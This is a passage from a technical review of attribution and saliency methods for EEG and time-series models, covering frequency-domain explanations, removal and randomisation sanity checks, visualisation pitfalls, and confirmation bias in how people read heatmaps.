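*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) had already extended LRP to frequencies by putting two extra layers in front of a trained network. The first converts the signal to frequencies and the second converts it back, so the network receives the same signal as before and needs no retraining. LRP can then pass relevance from the time points back to the frequencies. Suppose a time point has a relevance of 5 and a value of 10, made up of 12 from a slow wave and −2 from a fast one. The relevance is divided in proportion, so the slow wave gets 6 and the fast wave gets −1. Each wave's relevance is the sum of its shares over all time points, and the total relevance stays the same. The technique also works with other attribution methods. Kechris and colleagues show that, for frequencies, combining it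 with Integrated Gradients is equivalent to their own method, which covers more kinds of transformation.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested their maps on a network in which they had planted a shortcut. They added noise to a collection of spoken digits, but only to the recordings of "zero". The trained network labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. In the map over time, the only visible difference from a normal network was some relevance before and after the word. In the map over frequencies, the relevance lay below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

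They then examined a network that sorts heartbeats in ECG recordings into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the map over time highlighted the sharp spike that cardiologists also look at. The map over frequencies put much of the relevance at 0 Hz, which represents the signal's average. This was the most relevant component for 44.3% of the test beats, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relied on a shortcut. They may be right, but this highlight is also ambiguous. Each input is a single beat padded to a fixed length, so the average could partly reflect how long the beat lasted, which cardiologists do care about.

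A map over both time and frequency shows when relevant activity occurs and at what frequency, but greater precision in one means less in the other. The method cuts the signal into windows and finds the frequencies in each one. Short windows locate an event precisely in time but blur its frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues used artificial signals with known relevant frequencies. When they analysed the whole signal at once, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies. The share was 80% with windows half as long as the signal and 36% with windows a tenth as long. For EEG, a half-second window can only separate frequencies at least about 2 Hz apart, which makes it hard to tell the top of the theta band from the bottom of the alpha band.

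### Masking methods

Masking methods treat the model as a black box. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) switch off a random half of the frequencies, convert the rest back into a signal and record the model's score for the class. They repeat this thousands of times with different random masks. If $M_n(k)$ is 1 when mask n keeps frequency k and 0 when it does not, the relevance of that frequency is

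$$R_k = \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M_n(k)\,\hat y_n$$

where N is the number of masks, p is the chance of keeping a frequency and $\hat y_n$ is the score under mask n. This is roughly the average score over all the masks that kept frequency k.

On artificial signals, when the training data was noisy, the method ranked all the relevant frequencies at the top, compared with 64% for LRP and 52% for Integrated Gradients. With almost no noise, all three reached at least 99%.

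The drawback is that every frequency gets some relevance, because the average score never falls to zero. Brüsch and colleagues remove this background with a cutoff. On the artificial signals, where at most four frequencies were relevant, they kept the top 0.3%, or about four of 1,281. With real EEG, nobody knows how many to keep, and a strict cutoff will produce a map with only a few frequencies even if the model uses many.

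Removing single frequencies also leaves ripples in the signal, which the model may react to. *FLEXtime* (2024), from the same group, avoids this by splitting the signal into bands with smooth filters. It then searches for a small set of bands that preserves the prediction.

### The expectation built into a domain

Someone who makes a frequency map assumes that rhythms are what matter. If the model responds to a single sharp spike instead, the map will still seem to show that it uses rhythms, because a spike contains all frequencies. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen domain gives "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading". The table lists some warning signs.

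| Explanation domain | Suits a model that uses | Signs of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time points | A brief event, such as a spike | Regular stripes, or relevance spread over the whole recording |
| Frequencies | An ongoing rhythm | Relevance spread over most frequencies |
| Time and frequency | A rhythm that comes and goes | Highlights that move or merge when the window length changes |
| Independent components | A source that reaches many electrodes | Components that mix brain activity with artefacts |

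Sleep researchers describe the stages of sleep largely by frequency, so a frequency map suits a model that recognises them. *FLEXtime* presents average maps for one such model, which used a single EEG channel. For stage N2, the maps from both FLEXtime and Integrated Gradients peaked near 13 Hz. This fits sleep spindles, the bursts at 12 to 14 Hz that help experts recognise N2. Because that range is narrow, the match is less likely to be a coincidence.

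The match for REM sleep is weaker. FLEXtime had peaks at 5 and 24 Hz, which the paper relates to known activity at 2 to 6 Hz and 16 to 32 Hz. Those ranges cover 20 of the 50 Hz the recording can represent, so a randomly placed peak would fall in one of them 40% of the time. Integrated Gradients, applied to the same model, did not show the prominent peak at 24 Hz. For wakefulness, neither method highlighted the alpha rhythm that the literature describes. The paper suggests the electrodes were too far forward to pick it up well. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the paper counted the matches as support for the maps without counting the mismatch against them.

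A map can also look neat because of the method's settings. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) introduces XACT, which learns a mask that selects the parts of a time-frequency map to keep. XACT penalises masks that keep too much or change abruptly, and it can also penalise relevance where there is little signal. The paper compares XACT with LRP and FreqRISE on one sample of REM sleep, using three versions of the time-frequency domain. LRP and FreqRISE highlighted large areas. XACT highlighted a small spot at about 10 seconds and 5 Hz in all three versions, but it highlighted higher frequencies around 27 seconds in only two.

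Readers will probably prefer the XACT maps, but on the sleep data the parts that FreqRISE ranked highest preserved the prediction better. That measure has problems too. Keeping only the parts FreqRISE ranked highest raised the average probability of the correct stage to 0.95, although the model was right only 80% of the time. No method was best on every measure that Frehr and colleagues used.

### Combining thousands of attributions

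Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used four-second windows recorded at 200 samples per second from 64 electrodes, so each window has 64 × 800 = 51,200 attributions. One of their test sets contained 596 windows, or more than 30 million attributions. They combined all the windows into a single 64 × 800 table, then combined either the time points to get one number per electrode or the electrodes to get one number per time point.

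For one model, they measured how much information is lost by combining the maps. They overwrote the signals of ten electrodes one after another, starting with the most relevant, and scored how far the model's output moved towards "undecided". The score was 0.80 when they followed each window's own LRP ranking, 0.39 when they used the combined map's ranking for every window, and 0.05 when they used a random order. The combined map therefore contains information about the model, but it is much less useful for explaining individual decisions.

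Averaging over time can hide short events. Suppose one electrode has an attribution of 2 at 20 of the 800 time points and zero at the rest, while another has a constant 0.06. The averages are 0.05 and 0.06, so the second electrode looks more important, although the first one's peak attribution is more than 30 times as high.

Averaging time-resolved maps across windows only makes sense if the windows line up. In their study of emotions in virtual reality, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues started a new four-second window every second, so the same event could appear near the end of one window and near the beginning of another. An average over such windows can be almost flat even if every map has a sharp peak. Plotting a few single-trial maps next to the average will show whether this has happened.

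### Positive and negative values

Attributions with opposite signs can cancel out. In this example, electrode A is at +0.4 in half the trials and −0.4 in the rest, while electrode B is always at +0.1:

| | Half the trials | Other half | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode A | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Electrode B | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With signs, B looks more important and A disappears. With absolute values, A looks four times as important as B.

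Knowing why the sign changes helps in choosing between them. Suppose the model distinguishes imagined movements of the left and right hand with a single score, where positive means "left". If A is positive on all the left trials and negative on all the right ones, it helps separate the classes. B pushes the score towards "left" on every trial, which does nothing to separate them, yet the signed average ranks B higher. Drawing a separate map for each class solves this problem, and Širca and colleagues averaged some of their maps by class.

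But the sign may also follow noise, as it did for the suppressor in the two-channel example. If we average the signed attributions over many trials from the same condition, channel 1 gets 1 and channel 2, the suppressor, gets 0. If we average the absolute values instead, they get about 1.17 and 0.80, so the suppressor stays on the map. Here the signed average shows where the signal is, and the absolute average shows what the model depends on. This works cleanly because the model is linear and the noise averages out to zero, which we can't count on with a deep network. Still, a signed map for each class and one map of absolute values show more together than either does alone.

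The timing of taking absolute values also matters. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues took them after combining the windows, because retraining a model sometimes reversed all the colours. This makes the training runs comparable, but it cannot recover the attributions of an electrode like A, which had already cancelled out when the windows were combined.

### Scaling and colour

Plotting software often gives the largest value in each map the strongest colour, so a map with a maximum of 0.002 looks as vivid as one with a maximum of 2. Maps meant for comparison need a common scale, and every map needs a numbered colour bar.

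The lower end of the colour scale matters too. If four electrodes have attributions of 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.05, the first three look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 0.30, and a reader will see a group. On a scale from 0.26 to 0.30, the second electrode gets half the full colour and the third a quarter, so the first stands out and seems to be the only one that matters.

For signed values, the neutral colour has to represent zero. If the attributions run from −0.1 to +0.3 and the software spreads blue, white and red evenly over that range, white falls at +0.1. An electrode at +0.05 then appears pale blue, as if its signal were evidence against the class. For absolute values, a single colour running from light to dark avoids suggesting two opposing sides.

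Scaling can also affect the average across trials. Gradient times input can produce much larger values on some trials than on others, so a few extreme trials could determine the whole averaged map. For this reason, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues divided each trial's map by its largest absolute value before combining the maps. However, this gives a trial on which the model barely responded as much weight as any other.

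### Drawing the scalp

EEG researchers are used to seeing voltage drawn as a smooth, coloured map of the head. These maps interpolate between electrodes, which is reasonable for voltage because the skull and scalp blur the signal, and an electrode placed between two others would usually record something in between. Interpolating attributions can create a misleading pattern, because an attribution isn't a physical quantity that spreads over the scalp.

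If a model subtracts one electrode's signal from its neighbour's, the two electrodes may get attributions of 3 and −2, and the interpolated map will fade from red to blue between them. On a voltage map, a red patch next to a blue one can come from a single source in the folded cortex underneath, so a reader used to voltage maps could easily mistake the model's subtraction for a brain source.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues use flat-coloured Voronoi cells, which avoid such patterns. Every point on the drawing takes the colour of the nearest electrode. But the cells differ in size, so an electrode with few neighbours can get a large cell and look more important than it is. Coloured dots of equal size would avoid that. It also helps to label the colour bar "relevance" and to use different colours from the voltage maps in the same paper.

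### Does the drawing style change people's judgement?

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested this with photographs. The researchers assigned each of 90 people to one of three drawing styles: a mask that shows only the areas above a cutoff, contour lines, or a heatmap. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map, which differed only in the range of values displayed. They selected the versions that captured the object well. The researchers deliberately chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly.

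On average, people accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered more than the object and 2.4 when it covered too little. The same attributions could seem right or wrong to the same person, depending on the display range. Style made no significant difference on its own, but as the overlap between map and object increased, the number of accepted versions rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. When a map extended beyond the object, people accepted about four versions as a heatmap or contours but only 2.6 as a mask. Zhao and colleagues think that people used the shades to discount the weaker areas.

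Participants judged plausibility, meaning whether a map matched an object, and most of them probably knew little about AI. An EEG reader has no object outline to compare the map with, only a rough idea such as "somewhere over the motor cortex". If EEG readers are as forgiving as these participants of maps that cover too much, someone looking for motor activity will accept a smooth patch that spreads across C3 more easily than a single coloured cell beside C3.

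## Checking the attribution method before reading its maps

A clear map is useless if its attributions have little to do with how the model works. Before reading any maps, a researcher can check the method in four ways: try it on data with a known answer, remove what it highlights, randomise the model, and compare the result with what a model without the claimed ability would produce. These checks test whether the map reflects the model, but they cannot show whether a voltage came from the brain or the eyes.

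### Simulated EEG with a known answer

In a real recording, nobody knows exactly which signal a model ought to use. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, therefore made artificial recordings. They placed a source at a chosen spot in a computer model of the head, gave it a chosen signal and calculated the voltages it would produce at 62 electrodes. Then they added noise from other parts of the brain and from the sensors. They trained convolutional networks on three tasks, using recordings one second long:

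- **Time:** Two classes had a brief positive bump, at 60 or 900 milliseconds. The other two had a negative bump at 500 milliseconds, from different parts of the brain.
- **Frequency:** Each of four classes had a burst of about half a second in a different frequency band.
- **Location:** The two classes differed only in whether the source was in the left or right half of the brain.

At the lowest noise level, the networks were right at least 98% of the time, so they had learned to use the signals. The researchers then ran twelve attribution methods on the networks.

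For the time and frequency tasks, they measured the share of total relevance that fell within the period when the signal was present. For the location task, they compared the map with the true voltage pattern across the electrodes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two patterns have the same proportions. They also randomised the labels and, separately, the network's weights, and measured how much the maps changed. If a map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

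The table shows the results for most of the methods. DeepLIFT resembles LRP but passes back the difference between each unit's activation on the input and on a baseline. Guided backpropagation sends gradients backwards through the network and discards the negative ones along the way.

| Method | Finds the brief bump | Finds the electrodes | Map changes after randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input | Yes, DeepLIFT best | Yes | Yes |
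| Grad-CAM | No | Yes, among the best | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fairly well | No | In most tests |
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | No | Yes | Hardly |

The plain gradient was the most common method in the 33 EEG studies with model explanations that the researchers found in a literature search. It located the signals well, but its maps looked much the same after randomisation. Grad-CAM missed the brief bump because of its coarse resolution. It also can't produce a map of the electrodes if an earlier layer of the network has mixed them, as happens in many EEG networks. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP, with Grad-CAM as an alternative for locating electrodes when the model performs well.

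The scores are less strict than they sound. In the frequency task, the burst filled about half the recording, so a map that spread relevance evenly over the second would score about 0.5. The researchers counted anything above 0.55 as high. The task also tested only whether a map reveals when the burst happened, not whether it reveals the frequency. Cosine similarity can also be high for a map that doesn't distinguish between electrodes. If the true pattern over four electrodes is 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a flat map scores 0.88.

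More seriously, the location task can penalize a faithful map. The correct answer was where the signal appeared, but a good network may also use other electrodes to cancel noise, like the suppressor variables described earlier, and a faithful map would highlight those electrodes. The simulated recordings also contained no blinks or muscle activity. Real recordings can occasionally provide a known answer too, as in the heartbeat-detection task of Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues.

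### Seven methods on real EEG

Cui and colleagues tested seven methods on real recordings of people imagining movements, receiving feedback in a spelling task or driving in a simulator. They used two networks and about 1,000 recordings per task. Since the correct attributions were unknown, they tested whether the attributions predicted the model's behaviour. They set a short stretch of one electrode's signal to zero, added up the attributions for that stretch and measured how much the model's output changed. They did this 100 times per recording and correlated the sums with the changes.

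The median correlations for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT ranged from 0.4 to 1, depending on the task, the network and the length of the stretch. Those for plain gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution were mostly around zero, no better than for random maps.

In a linear model, setting an input to zero removes its weight times its value from the output. Gradient times input gives this product, but the plain gradient gives only the weight, which is how much the output changes per unit change in the input.

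This example also shows that the test favours the methods that won. In the linear case, all four of those methods measure contributions relative to an input of zero, and the test sets the input to zero. The ranking might have been different if Cui and colleagues had replaced the signal with something other than zeros.

Even the better methods produced some poor maps. For the longest stretches in the imagined-movement task, the correlations for individual recordings ranged from about 0.6 to 1 with one network, but from 0.2 to 0.8 with the other. In one recording, the map suggested that electrode CP3, behind the motor cortex, had contributed most to a wrong prediction. When the researchers set CP3 to zero, the model's confidence in that prediction rose from 0.60 to 0.98. The map's correlations were also low (0.09 to 0.59), so they rejected it. The other network's map for the same recording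 showed a similar pattern, but its correlations were between 0.74 and 0.89. Both maps looked about equally convincing, and only the tests distinguished them. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend publishing test results next to each map.

### Removing what the map highlights

Another common test removes the highlighted parts one after another, starting with the most relevant. If the ranking is right, the model's score should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues summarise the fall as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

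$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original input, $x^{(k)}$ is the input after k removals, f is the model's score for the class, L is the number of removals and the angle brackets stand for the average over all inputs. In this invented example, someone removes three electrodes, first in the map's order and then in random order:

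| Electrodes removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, map's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Score, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

For the map's order, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and their average is 0.375. We have to compare this with the average for the random order, because some models lose confidence whatever we remove. The difference between the two averages, 0.225, is the evidence for the map. Ma and Wang leave out the first term, which is always zero, and divide by L, so they would get 0.5 from the same curve. AOPC values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula and number of removals.

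Samek and colleagues tested heatmaps by replacing small squares of photographs with random colours, in the order each map ranked them. With the same classifier, maps made from plain gradients did worse than a random order on one set of photographs and, at least for the first replacements, better on another. The researchers suggest that the first set differed too much from the photographs the classifier had learned from.

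### Why a removed electrode is an unfamiliar input

Most EEG models take a fixed number of inputs, so when an electrode is removed, its signal has to be replaced with something, usually zeros. But clean recordings rarely contain a flat line, so the score of a model trained on them may fall because the input is unusual, even if the model didn't need that electrode.

Replacing data with zeros can also create new signals. If we set part of a 10 Hz wave to zero, the signal jumps at both ends of the gap, and a sharp jump contains many frequencies, including those of muscle activity. Many laboratories also subtract the average of all electrodes from each one, so that the voltages add up to zero at every moment. If we then set one electrode to zero, the voltages no longer add up to zero.

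The comparison by Širca and colleagues, mentioned earlier for BrainOmni, covered four foundation models that accept any number of electrodes. Each electrode had a 50% chance of being dropped. The table shows the average loss of accuracy over eight datasets, in percentage points:

| Model | Set to zero | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| REVE | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| LaBraM | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| NeuroRVQ | 11.9 | 4.8 |
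| BrainOmni | 12.8 | 2.4 |

Leaving the electrodes out removes the same information as replacing their signals with zeros, but accuracy fell less than half as much. BrainOmni ranked last when the researchers used zeros and second when they left the electrodes out.

The same doubt applies to electrode CP3 in the study by Cui and colleagues. The model's confidence may have risen because a flat CP3 signal happens to resemble the predicted class. The low correlations don't resolve this doubt, because that test also used zeros.

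Other replacements also have problems. Ma and Wang replace an electrode's signal with its mean, but filtering brings the mean of an EEG signal close to zero, so the result is nearly a flat line again. In one analysis, Širca and colleagues used filtered noise with the same strength as the remaining electrodes. This looks more like EEG, but the noise may happen to contain something the model responds to. No replacement is neutral, so it makes sense to run the test with two different ones. If the map's order beats a random order with both, unfamiliar inputs are less likely to explain the result.

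### Removal tests on foundation models

Ma and Wang compared six attribution methods on five EEG foundation models. They masked one electrode at a time and calculated the rank correlation between the attributions and the resulting drops in the model's output. A correlation of 1 means the electrodes have the same order in both rankings.

For the model CBraMod, on an abnormal clinical recording, five of the six methods scored between 0.96 and 0.99, but Grad-CAM scored 0.47. For another model, BIOT, on a normal recording, Integrated Gradients scored −0.35 and occlusion, which masks parts of the input and measures the drop in the model's output, scored −0.41. Neither value differed significantly from zero. Ma and Wang conclude that no method is best for every model, so a method that does well on one model needs a new test before it is used on another.

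The occlusion score of −0.41 is odd because occlusion and the test both work by masking. On another model, EEGMamba, occlusion reached 0.99 on a normal recording, as expected. The low score suggests that small differences in masking changed the order of the electrodes. BIOT may also be a poor model to explain, since it learned almost none of the tasks in the tests by Širca and colleagues.

Ma and Wang also tested maps over time, but for three of the models they divided each recording into only five segments. Five segments can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with the correct order, so a random map reaches 0.8 one time in 15. Four methods scored exactly 0.8 on CBraMod, which Ma and Wang consider moderate evidence that the maps are reliable. I would give it less weight than they do because two of the methods, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP,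 are so similar that they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simple tests in *Sanity checks for saliency maps*. In one, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones and made the maps again. In the other, they randomised the labels. Many methods produced much the same maps as before, and only plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, according to Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal's summary. This showed that a map can look convincing even if it reflects nothing the network has learned.

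But plain gradients failed the same kind of test on simulated EEG. The two studies used different data and networks, and details such as whether a map keeps the sign of the gradient may also affect the result. A method that passed on photographs therefore needs a new test on EEG.

Passing this test does not prove much by itself. A method that returned random numbers would pass, because its maps would change every time. The test can detect a method that ignores the model, but only a removal test or a known answer can confirm that a method describes the model correctly.

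A method can also fail this check without being faulty, because the map depends on the input as well as the model. Suppose a blink produces 100 microvolts at a forehead electrode while the others read about 10. In a linear model with random weights of similar size, gradient times input gives the forehead electrode about ten times as much relevance as any other. This is correct, because the random model does respond mostly to the blink. If the trained model also responds to the blink, both maps will highlight the forehead, and the similarity will come from the recording.

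Gradient times input passed the test on the simulated EEG, but those recordings contained no blinks. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on their own recordings, including ones with artefacts. They can also compare the attribution map with a map of signal strength at each electrode. If the two look the same, the attribution map may show little more than where the voltages were largest.

It is also hard to judge when a trained model's map is too similar to a random model's. A useful baseline is the correlation between maps from two models trained from different random starts. If that correlation is 0.80 and the correlation between the trained and random models' maps is 0.75, training has made little difference to the map, whereas a trained-to-random correlation of 0.10 would mean it has made a large difference.

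### A statistical test against random models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea to a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

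The paper reports a similar result with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its internal activity correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05). These correlations would probably disappear after correcting for the number of tests. But a simple classifier trained on the random model's activity also predicted sentiment better than chance, which the number of tests does not explain. The classifier could do this because random layers still pass on some information about the words they receive.

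The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many models that cannot have the claimed ability. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the result for the real model and $T_b$ the result for the b-th of B random models. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,\}}{B + 1}$$

where # counts the random models that do at least as well as the real one. Suppose a researcher claims that a model has learned to rely on the motor cortex, because 30% of its relevance falls on C3 and C4. If 3 out of 99 random models reach 30%, the p-value is (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. With only 20 random models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

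This test is much stricter than a comparison with guessing. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, a classifier using any layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment clearly better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. The experiment therefore gave no good evidence that training had added information about sentiment, although the trained model may still contain some.

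For attribution methods, the paper suggests using as T the correlation between the attributions and the effects of changing the input, which Cui and colleagues measured. But a good method should describe a random model just as well as a trained one. For a linear model with any weights, gradient times input perfectly predicts the effect of setting an input to zero, so the trained model could never score higher than the random ones. The correlation is useful for judging the method, but testing a claim about what the model has learned requires a T that measures the claimed property, such as the share of relevance on C3 and C4.

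Randomising a model's weights removes everything it has learned. A model trained on shuffled labels is still trained on the same recordings, with the same artefacts, and lacks only their connection to the labels, so it is the better comparison for a claim about that connection. A later section describes how human readers can use maps from such models.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. The EEG examples here are additions:

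- **Estimation error:** The result changes with the random start, the dataset or the settings, or someone has run many tests without correcting for it. For example, a highlight at C3 disappears when a researcher retrains the model.
- **Misspecification:** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind describes the model poorly. A map with one number per electrode cannot describe a model that relies on the timing between electrodes.
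- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** A researcher measures how much an electrode affects the score, then makes a claim about the brain.

Repeated training runs and corrections for multiple tests help with the first problem, and comparisons with suitable random models help with much of the fourth. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data and smaller p-values don't solve it.

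It illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network still works if we switch off B, which suggests that A produces the output, but it also still works if we switch off A instead, which suggests that B does. The explanations "only A", "only B" and "both" all predict the output perfectly, and preferring the simplest one leaves a tie between "only A" and "only B".

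A different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, so "only B" must be wrong. Doing the same with B rules out "only A". The right experiment is obvious in this network, but in a large one, finding it can be the hardest part.

The same thing can happen with two neighbouring electrodes that carry nearly the same signal. If a model can make its prediction from either one, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Removing both together shows that the model needs at least one of them.

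Experiments on the network cannot distinguish between some explanations of an EEG map, because the recording does not identify the source of a voltage. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a separate measurement of eye movements.

For example, Ma and Wang trained models to distinguish people with depression from healthy people. For CBraMod's predictions of depression, Integrated Gradients mainly highlighted frontal and central electrodes. Masking the electrodes one at a time produced nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.97), which is strong evidence that the model used those electrodes. Ma and Wang also note that the map fits earlier findings of abnormal frontal activity in depression. But frontal electrodes also pick up eye and muscle activity, and patients may blink or tense their faces differently from healthy people. The high correlation doesn't show whether the model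 relied on brain activity or on eye and muscle activity.

### Does a plausible map show that a model is good?

Širca and colleagues recommend that evaluations of EEG foundation models include attribution maps, so that researchers can judge whether the relevance falls in plausible places. That judgement can be worthless if the attribution method is unfaithful.

Suppose four models recognise imagined movements, two using signals from the motor cortex and two using eye movements. A faithful method produces two plausible maps and two implausible ones. A method that always highlights the middle of the head produces four plausible maps. Anyone who judges the methods by plausibility will choose the second method and wrongly conclude that all four models are good.

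Preferences for clear maps can also influence the choice of method. Širca and colleagues mainly used AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, but they used gradient times input for NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni because AttnLRP did not produce interpretable maps for them. They had a good technical reason for NeuroRVQ, where the relevance grew about a hundredfold in every block of the network. They also showed that the two methods gave similar maps for the other models, but this is little evidence about the two models for which the methods disagreed, and a clearer map is not necessarily more faithful. They also averaged only over correct predictions in the top quarter of confidence, so the maps don't show what the models rely on for wrong or less confident predictions.

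Their removal tests are better evidence than the maps. Setting the electrodes over the expected brain region to zero lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 8 for a control region. This suggests that the models rely on the expected regions, although the method of removal has the problems described above.

In one case, the map and the removal test seem to conflict. When CBraMod classified whether people's eyes were open or closed, its map highlighted the back of the head, as expected. But it lost 19.3 points whether the researchers removed the expected region or the control region. Either the map missed something the model used, or the flat lines disrupted the model. The researchers could not determine which, because CBraMod was not among the models that could run with electrodes left out.

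Širca and colleagues left one dataset of imagined movements out of their analysis of the maps. On this dataset, all six models lost more accuracy without the control region than without the motor region. The researchers attribute this to eye movements, which an earlier study had found in the same data. Excluding the dataset is reasonable if the aim is to study brain activity, but its recordings may be the most informative ones because they offered a rare chance to test whether the maps would reveal a known problem.

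## How a reader's expectations shape the reading

In the earlier example with electrodes F7 and F8, the map was faithful, but the reader misread it because of what they expected to find in the frontal lobes. EEG readers had this problem long before heatmaps. *The wondrous eyes of a new technology*, a history of early EEG research on psychopathy and delinquency, quotes the observation that "no two electroencephalographers interpret all EEG's in exactly the same manner". Someone who reads an EEG heatmap has to interpret both the recording and the model.

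### Confirmation bias, ordinary error and over-trust

Confirmation bias is mostly unintentional. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who diagnose themselves with AI help, draws on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson. He found that the bias affects what people search for, how they interpret ambiguous evidence and what they remember. The bias gets stronger when people have committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when its source seems credible and when they have a personal reason to want a certain answer. A researcher who has spent two years on a model of imagined movements may well meet all four conditions when reading its heatmap.

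Other mistakes can look the same from the outside. Suppose a heatmap for imagined movements of the left hand highlights C4, on the right side of the head, and three people read it:

- Anna mixes up the odd and even numbers and reports activity on the left. This is an ordinary error. It has nothing to do with what she expected, and a labelled drawing would have prevented it.
- Ben knows that the model is 95% accurate and assumes that whatever it highlights must be the right signal. He over-trusts the model and would have accepted a highlight anywhere.
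- Clara expects the motor cortex. She accepts the highlight at C4 immediately but would have dismissed one on the forehead as noise. This is confirmation bias.

An experiment could distinguish the three readers. Clara would read the same map differently if we told her that the task was about vision. Ben would change his mind if he heard that the model barely beats chance. Neither piece of information would affect Anna's mistake.

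Published studies sometimes describe over-trust as confirmation bias. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk an image, a model's prediction and an explanation of it, and asked how confident they were in the prediction. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For photographs of everyday objects, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, participants would have judged about 53% of the bird predictions correctly.

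Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But they chose birds because non-experts find the species hard to tell apart, and they removed the species names, so most participants had little belief of their own to confirm. These participants seem to have gone along with the model, as Ben did. The experiment also can't show that the maps caused their trust, because nobody judged the predictions without seeing an explanation.

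In another task, participants saw four predictions, each with a map, and had to pick the correct one. For the birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For the everyday objects, accuracy fell slightly when the researchers also showed the object's true name. They suspect that the name made people favour maps that fitted the object well. This is closer to confirmation bias, because the name gave people something to expect.

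Over-trust can also mean not checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept an AI's suggestions for a shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, participants looked more at the explanations and less at the plan, but they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The paper concludes that the explanations reassured people and took the place of checking. An EEG reader can make the same mistake by studying the heatmap without opening the recording.

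### Where expectations enter an inspection

A researcher starts with more maps than anyone can look at. Suppose a dataset has 200 trials and 64 electrodes, and the strongest attribution in each trial falls on a random electrode. About six trials (200 × 2/64) will then peak at C3 or C4, enough to fill a figure with convincing examples of motor activity. A researcher could choose these examples without being dishonest. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that people look for explanations that fit their expectations and avoid ones that challenge them. Example maps are more useful with a count of how often their pattern occurs. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues label the maps in their main figure "exemplary" and statistically assess how consistently the patterns recur across training runs.

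The choice of method and colour scale offers more opportunities. Three attribution methods, two ways of averaging and two colour scales give 12 versions of a map. If each has a 10% chance of showing a patch over the motor cortex by accident, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

Real versions resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 10%. A researcher who stops at the first version that "works" will probably remember the others as failed settings. Such a decision can seem sensible at the time, as with Širca and colleagues' switch to gradient times input for two models.

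The reader then notices expected highlights more than others. A map for hand movements might have four equally strong spots, at C3, at CP3 just behind it, at F8 near the right temple and at T7 above the left ear. A reader who expects motor activity will describe C3 and CP3 as the pattern and the other two as noise, while one who suspects eye movements will start with F8. The FLEXtime paper's treatment of the missing alpha rhythm, described earlier, is an example of the same habit with frequencies.

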